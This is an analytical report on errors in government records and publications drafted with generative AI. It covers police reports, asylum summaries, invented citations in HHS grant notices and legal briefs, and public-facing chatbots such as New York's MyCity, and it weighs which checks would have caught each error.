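The law has no risk classes, so a report on a stolen bicycle needs the same notice and signature as one on a fatal shooting. This avoids arguments about classification, but the most serious reports get no extra check. By signing, officers vouch for the facts but don't commit to watching the video, the check that would catch the raised hands. Watching takes as long as the encounter did, so a department might sensibly require it only for reports on arrests and the use of force.

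The AI's first draft may turn out to be more useful than the officer's signature. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the draft will let judges, defense lawyers and auditors see which parts of the report the officer wrote. EFF had complained that the software deliberately obscures this. If the draft contains the phrase "reached for his waistband", a defense lawyer can ask whether the officer remembers that and check the phrase against the video.

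According to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, California was the first state to require police to disclose AI use publicly, although EFF mentions that Utah is also passing laws on these tools.

### ChatGPT and reports on the use of force

An immigration agent in the Chicago area gave a general-purpose chat tool much less to work from. In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, a case about force against protesters and journalists, federal judge Ellis (2025) reviewed body-camera video. In a clip from October 3, 2025, the agent gave ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asked it to compile a narrative for a report. Any other detail in the narrative would have to be a guess.

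Ellis wrote in a footnote that, to the extent agents use ChatGPT to write use-of-force reports, it further undermines their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". Fortune (2025) described this as a judge calling out agents for using AI to write such reports, but Ellis identified only one instance, and the rest of the footnote is conditional. The video is good evidence that one agent used ChatGPT for a report, but it is only a suspicion that AI caused any of the inaccuracies.

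Video shows clear inaccuracies in the agents' reports. One agent reported that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", but they were just standing at least 30 feet away when agents first used force. In another incident, agents reported that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them, but the video shows agents taking a protester's bike and throwing it aside.

A government witness named Parra, who had been in the field only four or five times during the operation, based much of a written declaration on these reports. Ellis refused to rely on Parra's generalizations because the video contradicted the reports. In a case without video, a judge might have only the agents' word against the protesters'.

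The Department of Homeland Security should treat AI drafting of agents' use-of-force reports as high-impact, because supervisors and courts use these reports to judge whether the force was lawful. The reports don't fit neatly into OMB's high-impact class, since they record an action instead of leading to one. Ellis's footnote doesn't mention any classification, approval or required check. Comparing each report with the video would have caught the errors, whether or not AI wrote them.

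An appeals court later stayed Ellis's order restricting the agents, calling it overbroad, according to Particle News. The ruling was about the order's scope, so it doesn't settle whether the reports were accurate.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has piloted two generative tools. One summarizes the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarizes official notes on conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the design and the time savings.

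| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Technical specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. This output check was thorough and produced a public error rate, which OMB doesn't require of US agencies. The Home Office didn't say how serious the faults were, so the 9% could include both a wrong date and a missing account of torture.

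Reviewers sampled decisions made with and without the tool, found similar quality, and traced no poor decision to a summary. But the specialists had removed the faulty summaries before caseworkers could see them, so the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would have noticed the faults. If the Home Office rolled out the tool without the specialists, a caseworker who decided five cases a week would get a faulty summary about every two weeks.

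The 23 minutes saved are 32% of the usual time for reviewing a transcript, so the average fell from about 72 minutes to 49. These figures come from caseworkers' own logs and exclude the time specialists spent checking the summaries. If a specialist needed more than 23 minutes to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript, the department as a whole lost time.

Officially, the summary doesn't replace any stage of the process, so caseworkers must still read the transcript. When they use the search tool, they must open the full policy note. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), repeated that caseworkers cannot use the summarizer to decide a claim. It is hard to tell how closely caseworkers follow these rules in practice. An outline can help them read a transcript faster, but some of the 23 minutes saved may come from skipping pages, and for those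 pages they depend on the summary.

The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, which made doubtful statements harder to check. About six of the 26 survey respondents were not fully confident in the summaries. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people don't always notice such influence.

Critics dispute that the tools are merely aids. EIN, an immigration law website, reports a legal opinion that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" rather than just index the sources. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for independent review of published findings and comprehensive guidance for caseworkers.

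The UK has no risk classes, so the Home Office had to decide for itself what checks an asylum summary needed. It chose well for the pilot. For a full rollout, it should add the page references and regularly have someone compare a sample of summaries with the transcripts, starting from each transcript so that omissions show up.

### A football match that never took place

The Home Office knew which texts came from AI. At West Midlands Police, the chief constable denied that officers had used it at all.

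In November 2025 Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club. On October 16 the city's safety advisory group for large events recommended that Maccabi's fans get no tickets. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for a new meeting on October 24. The police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place.

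*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) describes an investigation by the chief inspector of police forces, made at the government's request. One interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Craig Guildford, the chief constable, had told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force hadn't used AI to prepare the report. According to Commsrisk, Guildford wrote to the committee on January 14, 2026, the day of Cooke's letter, and admitted that Copilot was the source.

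Several people could have caught the error. The silver commander, the officer responsible for the operational plan, wrote the report, and someone at the most senior level of the force approved it. Some of the material never went through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the force hadn't properly validated what it relied on. Anyone could have found the mistake quickly by checking West Ham's results for that month.

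Classifying the use in advance would probably not have helped, because asking a chatbot about old football matches is one of the most harmless uses of AI in government. The stakes became high when an officer put the answer into a report about excluding a group of people from a public event. Checking everything that went into the report would have worked however the officer had found the information.

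Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* describes the error as behind the ban, which is too strong. The advisory group made its original decision after an oral briefing that didn't include the false match, eight days before it received the written report. Cooke says the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, but blames confirmation bias more than any single error.

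Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said she had no confidence in Guildford, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). Guildford then retired, according to a headline in Feedbagel's *UK Police Blame Microsoft Copilot AI for Fabricated Football Match*.

### Social workers' notes

British councils have begun using AI tools to transcribe social workers' conversations and draft notes from them. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text. In a 37-hour week, that is about 25 hours, so a tool that saved a fifth of that time would free five hours for seeing people.

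The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland in 2025, according to the advice charity CASCAIDr (2026). The social workers took full responsibility for the notes. But they differed widely on how reliable the tools were and what "human in the loop" meant, according to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*.

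The interviews can't establish an error rate, but a small error could do harm. Suppose a mother says "I used to drink every night", and the note records that she drinks every night. The social worker who heard her will probably notice the mistake if they read the note that afternoon. A colleague who takes over the case next year won't, and may cite the note in a report on whether the children are safe at home.

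Parker (2026), writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice*, thinks the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people but need robust regulation, testing and guidance. Most of that currently falls to each council, because no national classification requires a particular check. A council could start by requiring social workers to check every statement about violence, drinking or self-harm against the recording on the day of the visit, and to keep the recording until they have done so.

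### A refusal letter with the wrong job

In February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist at McMaster University with a PhD in the immunology of aging. IRCC said Adé's job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. It listed the duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting. Adé had never done any of this or claimed to, according to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), an immigration lawyer's column that draws on the Toronto Star's reporting.

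The department disclosed at the bottom of the letter that it had used generative AI in reviewing the application and that an officer had verified all the generated content. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) reports that when the Star asked about the case, the department replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it. The department has therefore admitted using AI on the file, but it has not said that AI invented the duties. Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, suspects a hallucination, which is plausible, but an officer who confused two applicants' files could have produced the same letter.

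The disclosure is puzzling because IRCC's own 2025 briefing note, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, rules out generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". Perhaps officials regard a summary of an applicant's duties as processing rather than decision-making. That distinction is hard to sustain under Canada's directive on automated decisions, which also covers tools that only summarize client information for officers.

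Whatever the source of the error, the officer's check failed to catch it. Reading for plausibility should have been enough, because immunologists don't normally build robot panels, and comparing the list with Adé's application would have confirmed the error. Officers may have little time for such checks. Immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed points to internal figures suggesting that they spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Adé applied for permanent residence, so the officer may have spent longer on the application.

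Adé's lawyer asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file.

### Errors in human records

Officials also put false statements in files without AI. Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the West Midlands report and attributes none to Copilot. Some were worse than the invented match. For example, West Midlands Police wrote that Maccabi fans in Amsterdam had thrown innocent members of the public into the river. According to the Dutch police, one Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

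People can also make errors that look like hallucinations. In 2024 Canada's refugee tribunal took away a man's refugee status, relying on a quotation from the Federal Court about whether criminal harassment is a serious crime. A judge sent the case back in November 2026, finding that the quotation doesn't appear in any of the court's rulings. But nobody raised AI in the proceedings, and the tribunal directs its members not to use it in their decisions. The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doesn't believe AI was involved and attributes the error to carelessness, according to Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*.

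Comparing AI records with perfect ones would therefore be unfair, but good comparisons are scarce. The Home Office didn't count the mistakes in caseworkers' own notes, so nobody can say whether a 9% fault rate is better or worse than theirs. The closest evidence is from medicine, where Asgari and colleagues found that clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the AI's.

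An AI draft of a police report could sometimes give a more honest account than the officer would, because software that works from audio has no stake in whether the use of force was justified. If the software drafted "the crowd chanted" and the officer changed this to "the crowd became increasingly hostile", keeping the first draft would reveal the change. This advantage disappears when the officer supplies the facts, as the agent who used ChatGPT did.

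One advantage of human errors is that someone can ask the author about them. An officer can usually explain what they saw or where they got the information for a sentence they wrote, but may not remember the point at all if they only approved an AI draft. A caseworker who reads the file years later can't tell which sentences the officer wrote unless the record identifies the parts AI drafted.

### Showing the record to its subject

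The subject of a record often knows things that no reviewer does, and has a much stronger reason to read it carefully. Adé could tell that the job in the letter wasn't hers as soon as she read it. Maccabi Tel Aviv would have known that it hadn't played West Ham, and a mother knows whether she still drinks. Subjects can also spot omissions, which reviewers find hardest to catch, because they remember what they said.

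Agencies seldom use this knowledge before they act. The Home Office doesn't tell asylum applicants when it uses the tools in their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*. Adé saw the false duties only after they had become the reason for a refusal. In Birmingham, outsiders scrutinized the report after a leak. The Sunday Times obtained a document, apparently the October 24 report, and asked the Dutch police about it. The police didn't recognize parts of what it attributed to them.

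There are sometimes good reasons to keep a draft from the people it describes. A suspect who read a draft police report could learn who the witnesses were, and a violent parent could learn what a child had told a social worker. People may also dispute statements that are true but damaging, and waiting for their comments delays every case. They can't catch every error either. An asylum applicant can correct an account of their own arrest, but probably not a summary of British policy on their country.

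None of this is a strong reason to withhold an interview summary from the person interviewed, who already knows everything that should be in it. The Home Office could send applicants the summary in a language they read, allow a week for corrections, and have the caseworker compare any disputed statement with the transcript. Applicants could point out what needs checking but could not change the record themselves. If a police report has to stay confidential during an investigation, the department can keep the recording and the first draft so that the defense can check disputed statements against them before trial.

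## Invented citations in official reports, rules and court papers

A person can object to a false statement in their case record, but there is usually no such person to object to a false footnote in a policy report. Few readers open the source, and a scientist whose name is on an invented study may never hear about it. Yet a report or a grant notice can redirect far more money than a single benefit decision, and a legal brief can influence how a judge reads the law.

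OMB's high-impact class fits these documents badly because it mainly covers decisions that affect people's rights, services or safety. None of the 15 presumed categories covers drafting policy reports, regulations or briefs. A notice that changes who can win a grant affects access to a program, so an agency could class the drafting as high-impact under the general definition. But it could also reasonably argue that officials chose the policy and the AI only helped with the background section. The agency might then report the drafting in its inventory only collectively, with other common commercial uses.

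### The teen pregnancy grants

The clearest example so far is *Hennepin County v. HHS*, a lawsuit over federal grants to prevent teen pregnancy. Congress appropriated $101 million for the program in 2026. By law, about three quarters of the grant money must fund copies of programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest pays for testing new ones.

On June 23, 2026, HHS published two notices inviting grant applications under new terms, which required grantees to teach abstinence and "body literacy", a loosely defined idea about understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later, HHS canceled nearly all the existing grants, which paid for more than 50 programs (Langreo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*). Two counties and two nonprofits sued.

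The footnotes in the two notices cited seven articles. On July 4 a legal assistant for the plaintiffs tried to find them. A lawyer described the search in a sworn declaration attached to Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

| Article as HHS cited it | What the legal assistant found |
|---|---|
| Hall, on factors in unintended pregnancy | No such article in the journal issue or on Hall's CV |
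| Klaus, on abstinence and teen fertility awareness | Nothing similar on the publisher's website or in Klaus's listed papers |
| Polis and Zabin, "Missed Conception" | A similar title by the same authors in another journal |
| Manhart and others, on sexual partners among adolescents | A similar title in another journal, about adults aged 18 to 39 |
| Sinai and others, on fertility awareness methods | Not in the cited journal issue, but a similar title in another journal |
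| O'Donnell, on the definition of health promotion | The article exists |
| Hebert-Beirne and others, on a pelvic health curriculum | The article exists |

Checking these references required no knowledge of public health. The assistant searched for each one on Google and found exact matches for the last two. It then checked the index of the cited journal issue and the authors' lists of publications. HHS had cited the Hall article as pages 1–8 of an issue whose print articles begin at page 388. The Klaus result is a little less certain, because a small institute's 2004 publication might exist only on paper.

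The three altered references are more dangerous than the two that seem to be invented outright, because someone who knows the field would recognize the authors and perhaps half remember the title. The real Manhart study can't support a claim about adolescents, since its subjects were adults. Public Citizen (2026), whose lawyers also represent the plaintiffs, makes a similar objection about the Sinai article. HHS cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but the real article reviews how well certain family planning methods work.

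AI use is suspected but not confirmed. Public Citizen called it a reasonable inference from the errors, and HHS did not answer The Washington Post's request for comment, according to HealthDay (2026). İlter found that fabricated references often resemble real ones, which makes the inference plausible. But an official could also have copied the references from another bibliography that contained them. Looking up the references would have exposed the errors in either case, while classifying HHS's AI uses would not have helped if nobody there used a chatbot for the notices.

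### What the citations contributed to the ruling

On August 19, 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily barred HHS from applying the new policy. In the *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he found the policy likely "arbitrary and capricious", meaning unreasonable or not reasonably explained. US courts set aside agency actions on this ground.

Cooper gave three main reasons. First, the policy was vague. HHS had told grantees not to "normalize" teenage sexual activity but had not explained what that meant, so they could only guess whether a lesson on condoms was allowed. Second, the policy seemed to conflict with the evidence and with what Congress wanted. Third, HHS had made large changes, such as dropping its expert review of which programs work, without acknowledging or explaining them.

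Under the second reason, Judge Cooper briefly remarked that the cited studies appeared not to exist or not to support HHS's claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The judge made no finding about how the errors arose.

Other evidence on the same point was stronger. HHS itself had written of a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, and nobody had identified a tested program centered on it, although most of the money has to go to tested programs. HHS didn't answer the plaintiffs' evidence that abstinence-only teaching generally fails. Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence education, which suggests that it didn't want the $101 million spent the same way. HHS would probably still have lost if it had deleted the footnotes. HealthDay gives the citations more weight, saying the judge traced the evidence problem to signs of AI.

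Still, the false references hid how little research there was for a requirement that HHS was about to impose on every grantee. Without them, HHS had two articles left, one defining health promotion and the other about what girls learned from lessons on pelvic health. An official who looked up all seven references before publication would have discovered this.

The ruling is preliminary. Cooper warned that tentative conclusions reached on a fast schedule might change once the court has the full record. The government had said it couldn't fully argue the merits in an emergency proceeding. Cooper also declined to restore the canceled grants for now, because another court may have sole authority over them.

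### Three more reports

HHS had a similar problem a year earlier, in May 2025, when a commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. HealthDay reports that The Washington Post counted 522 scientific footnotes, at least 21 of which had dead links, and that several of the cited studies did not exist. Some of the web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to references, which is strong evidence that somebody used AI to collect at least part of the bibliography. The administration didn't admit this. The White House blamed formatting, and officials replaced the report with a corrected version.

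The missed check, clicking the links, was very simple. The consequence was mostly embarrassment, which evidently wasn't enough to make the department look up seven references 13 months later.

Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the 2025 report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment about unlawful welfare debts. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used a GPT-4o tool, and repaid the last installment of its fee. It did not admit that AI had caused the errors. The department said the recommendations were unaffected.

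That may be true, but it is a weak defense. If the recommendations didn't depend on the cited works, the citations misled readers about the basis for them. Deloitte should have checked the references before delivering the report, and the department could have checked a sample before paying.

One of the five cases in Bhattacharya (2026), *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, is South Africa's draft national AI policy. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew it in April 2026 after journalists found references to articles that did not exist. Malatsi thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, so the government accepted the suspicion without establishing exactly what had happened. Because the draft was still out for public comment and not yet binding, the error was much easier to correct than HHS's, which came with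 conditions for that year's grants.

### Briefs with real cases and false quotations

Lawyers have a personal duty to check what they cite, whatever software they use. In US federal courts, a lawyer who files a brief certifies that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who files invented citations can be fined, reprimanded or disbarred.

Rudy Renfer, a Justice Department lawyer with 30 years' experience, filed a brief in late 2025 defending a change in the drugs that the military's health plan covers. According to the *Amended Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, Renfer admitted under oath to accidentally saving another document over the draft, panicking, using AI to catch up and not going back to verify the quotations.

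The three decisions at issue all exist, so checking only the case names would not have revealed the brief's errors. The brief quoted phrases such as "mere allegations" that do not appear in the decision cited. It cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. It also claimed that an appeals court had refused to consider certain evidence, but that case was about whether courts could review a federal agency's opinion at all.

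The opposing party caught the errors. Renfer first called them "clerical" and didn't mention AI in the written explanation or in an opening statement to the court. The court held that meaning to check is no excuse, because by now any lawyer can foresee that AI will invent authorities. The court would have imposed a heavier penalty, but it settled on a public reprimand because the department had reportedly fired Renfer. In a footnote, the court observed that the brief's legal arguments were valid, so Renfer could have supported them with real quotations.

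The US attorney who ran the office responded with two mandatory courses on professional conduct and a memo telling lawyers to verify every quotation "with your eyes". In November 2026 the Justice Department's ethics office reported on a case that matches Renfer's and found the violations intentional, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026). The ethics office referred the lawyer to a unit that can recommend discipline by a state bar. A second lawyer in the same announcement had breached confidentiality by uploading protected documents to a public AI tool, a violation unrelated to invented citations.

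City and state lawyers have also filed court papers with invented citations. ABA Journal's *2 government attorneys resign over use of fake AI citations* reports that two attorneys for New Orleans resigned after a judge found nine made-up cases in a January 2026 motion. An investigation found that they had used AI. In Minnesota, the attorney general defended a law against deepfakes with a sworn declaration from a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The professor later admitted that the declaration cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third.

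### Two judges withdraw their orders

Opposing lawyers and the judge can still catch a false citation in a brief. In July 2025, federal judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew their own rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out false quotations and other errors. Wingate's order named parties who weren't in the lawsuit.

Both judges later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI was involved. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT without permission, and a law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Each office entered its draft on the public docket before the usual review. Both judges had a rule about checking, but the step that should have stopped an unchecked draft from going out failed.

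Wingate then required a second clerk to review each draft, with printouts of the cited cases attached. This is a good rule because a supervisor can see at a glance whether the printouts are there, which is harder to do when staff are only told to "verify" a document.

OMB's memo binds executive agencies, not courts, so it wouldn't have applied anyway. The EU's AI Act treats AI that helps judges research and interpret the law as high-risk, but the duties that come with that classification haven't taken effect yet.

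### Older rules that match checks to stakes

For more than 20 years, US agencies have had rules about the quality of what they publish. Congress passed the Information Quality Act in 2000 as a short provision in a spending law. OMB issued guidelines under it in 2002 and a bulletin on peer review in 2004. M-25-21 refers agencies to the information-quality rules.

| What the agency publishes | What it must do |
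|---|---|
| Information of any kind, with some exceptions | Review it for accuracy, usefulness and security before release, and let affected people ask for corrections |
| "Influential" information, with a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions | Be open enough about data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the results |
| Influential scientific information | Also get a peer review |
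| A highly influential scientific assessment, for example one that could have an effect of more than $500 million in a year or that is novel or controversial | Meet stricter rules on the reviewers' expertise and independence, and publish a response to their report |

This graded system works better for documents than the high-impact class does. The level depends on the effects the information could have, not on the tool that produced it. An agency can't avoid the rules by arguing that AI wrote only the background section, because that section is information too. The rules also cover human authors who are careless or copy from a bad bibliography.

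Existing rules already required HHS to check the references in the "Make America Healthy Again" report. A broad, controversial assessment of the science on children's health seems to belong in the last row of the table, where the rules are strictest. The grant notices are harder to place. They influenced an important public policy, but the peer-review bulletin exempts information released with routine rules that change grant programs, and HHS could argue that grant notices are similar enough to be exempt too. Even then, it would have had to review the notices for accuracy.

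### Why the older rules didn't prevent these cases

The agency itself decides which level applies, as it does under M-25-21. Officials in a hurry have a strong incentive to conclude that their document isn't influential.

False references may survive peer review because reviewers mostly examine methods and conclusions and tend to assume that the sources exist. Until recently that was a fair assumption, since inventing a plausible study took some effort and few honest authors would do it. Now an honest author can cite an invented study by accident. The rules require accuracy in general terms but don't assign anybody to open the sources.

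Enforcement is weak too. People affected by bad information can ask the agency to correct it and can appeal to the same agency if it refuses, but they mostly can't go to court. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. An official who skips the review therefore mainly risks a correction request months later.

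Court review of agency reasoning has much more force. The plaintiffs who sued HHS got their injunction eight weeks after the notices came out. But a court can normally review only a final action with legal consequences, and a report that only makes recommendations has none. The "Make America Healthy Again" report could influence policy for years without anyone being able to challenge its footnotes directly. Somebody also has to be harmed, find lawyers and sue. One of the nonprofits had begun laying off staff by the time Cooper ruled.

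Invented sources don't necessarily decide such a case, either. If an agency cites ten real studies and two invented ones, a judge may well find that the real ones are enough. That is sensible, but it means the fear of losing in court mostly deters agencies with little other evidence.

The lawyers' duty works best of these, probably more because there is an opponent than because of the duty itself. The other side in a lawsuit has a strong incentive to look up every cited case, knows how to find it and has to reply within weeks. Renfer's errors were caught in the next brief. This protection is much weaker when the other side is, say, an immigrant without a lawyer. Government reports have no assigned opponent, and in all three examples above an academic or a journalist checked the citations, unpaid by the agency.

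The information-quality guidelines don't cover court filings, so the two systems barely overlap, but together they cover nearly every US document described here. Neither requires anyone to look up the sources before publication and show that they did.

### Drafting regulations with Gemini

A regulation has more force than a report and can stay in effect for decades. In January 2026 the news organization ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft, trains, trucks and pipelines, planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, reportedly told staff that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and that the department didn't need perfect rules: "We want good enough." ProPublica also reported that the department had already used Gemini on an unpublished aviation rule.

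The department argues that generative AI would speed up rulemaking, and the argument has some merit. Rules can take years to issue, and if a rule would prevent ten deaths a year, each year of delay means ten more deaths. Much of the text that accompanies a rule is standard wording that few people would miss writing. A proposed rule normally goes out for public comment, so outsiders can find mistakes before it becomes binding.

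Courts judge a rule on the reasons the agency gave for it, and staff find out while drafting whether they have any. An engineer who can't find a study to justify a braking distance will raise the problem. If the engineer drafts with Gemini, it may cite a study that doesn't exist, and the problem may go unnoticed. The teen pregnancy notices show what could result, although nobody has established that AI wrote them.

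Public comment is less useful for catching errors if agencies also use AI to summarize the comments. If a summary of 20,000 comments leaves out the only one pointing out that a braking distance is wrong, the error stays in the rule. Opponents also have a reason to sue, because agencies must respond to significant comments.

Using AI to draft a safety rule should count as high-impact if staff take the rule's numbers or evidence from the output. If an engineer supplies both and Gemini only arranges the prose, it probably shouldn't, and checking the draft against the engineer's notes would be enough.

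### Looking up a source and reading it

Checking that a source exists takes little time. Even at a generous half hour each, HHS could have looked up its seven articles in three and a half hours before changing the terms of a $101 million program. At five minutes each, the 522 footnotes on children's health would have taken one person about 44 hours to check. Software could have done most of that work in minutes, leaving someone to review the references it flagged.

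Quotations are nearly as easy to check. Searching a court decision for the words "mere allegations" takes a minute and would have exposed several of the errors in Renfer's brief.

Someone has to read a source to find out whether it has been misdescribed. No search would have revealed that an appeals court decided a different question from the one in the brief. At 30 minutes each, reading the sources behind 522 footnotes would take about 260 hours, or six to seven weeks of full-time work. That is reasonable for a report meant to redirect national health policy, but far too much for an ordinary leaflet.

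An agency could reasonably look up every reference in everything it publishes, and read the sources only for claims that its decision depends on. For each such claim, the author would save the supporting passage, much as Wingate now requires printouts, and a second person would check the claim against it. HHS would then have needed a passage showing that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. Judging by the plaintiffs' account of the Sinai article, HHS would not have found one there.

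## Chatbots that answer the public directly

When a government chatbot tells a shop owner what the minimum wage is, no official checks the answer first, as someone could with a report or a brief. The agency therefore has to test the chatbot before release, build checks into the software, or review a sample of answers afterwards. Such a review mostly helps later users, because the agency often doesn't know who received a wrong answer.

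### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer questions about running a business. In 2024 reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that it encouraged people to break the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), the chatbot wrongly said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot also failed to answer correctly about the minimum wage.

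The reporters were looking for failures, so their tests don't give an error rate. But the tests show that a wrong answer may harm someone other than the person who asked, such as a tenant who loses an apartment because of an answer that only the landlord saw.

Mayor Eric Adams told staff to fix the problems and kept the chatbot running. The city also rewrote the notice on the chatbot's page, according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). The new notice called the chatbot "a beta product" and told people to double-check its answers and not to use them as legal advice, even though the tool was meant to tell business owners what the rules are.

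In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. City auditors examined it that year for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). In the technology office's own review of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, the chatbot had left 23 unanswered, including one about who the mayor was. When the auditors asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot said it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word.

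The technology office claimed that more than 95% of answers were accurate, but it had left some questions out of the total. The auditors counted every question and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. They also reported that 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August (71%) were dissatisfied. The office preferred to divide the complaints by all answers, which gave about 2% but treated everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied. The 71% isn't an error rate either, since dissatisfied people are probably more likely to leave a rating.

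The auditors recommended structured tests to find the chatbot's flaws. The office replied that it already ran such tests, but supplied only a one-page summary of a 2023 test. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and has since removed it, according to City & State New York's *Eric Adams was all in on AI* (2026).

### The Canada Revenue Agency's two chatbots

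The Canada Revenue Agency introduced a chatbot called Charlie in 2020. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested it for an audit of the agency's phone service, *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), by asking two questions each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, while other public AI tools answered five. Because the auditors asked only six questions, Charlie's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

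The result is not evidence against generative AI, because the Charlie that the auditors tested was rule-based, meaning it picked its answers from scripts (CFJC Today, *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI*, 2025). Auditor General Karen Hogan told members of Parliament that Charlie held only general information on personal income tax (transcript on openparliament.ca), so it may have lacked the information to answer four of the six questions.

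The CRA had already been running a generative version since March 24, 2025, according to The Anchor's *Experts in artificial intelligence say it's risky for the Canada Revenue Agency*. It answered over 1.5 million questions from April to August, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's briefing for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). In November the agency planned to expand the chatbot's source material from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000.

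Nardi (2025) reports in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* that the agency put the generative version's accuracy at about 90% in pre-release tests. If that rate held in public use, about 150,000 of the 1.5 million answers were wrong. The CRA told Parliament that it couldn't determine exactly how many answers were correct without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but a random sample of a few hundred answers would give a good estimate.

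Another Canadian team has done this with AI Answers, a generative service for the whole federal website. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) describes three trials between June 2025 and January 2026. In the second trial, experts scored 994 of the 2,866 answers and found errors in 5%. They rated only 80.5% as fully correct and useful, so roughly one scored answer in seven had no outright error but needed improvement.

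### GOV.UK Chat

The British government was slower to release its chatbot. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built a first prototype in July 2023 and invited 1,000 people to try it, according to Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues*. About 70% found the answers useful. But GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK, and that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. GDS kept testing the chatbot instead of releasing it.

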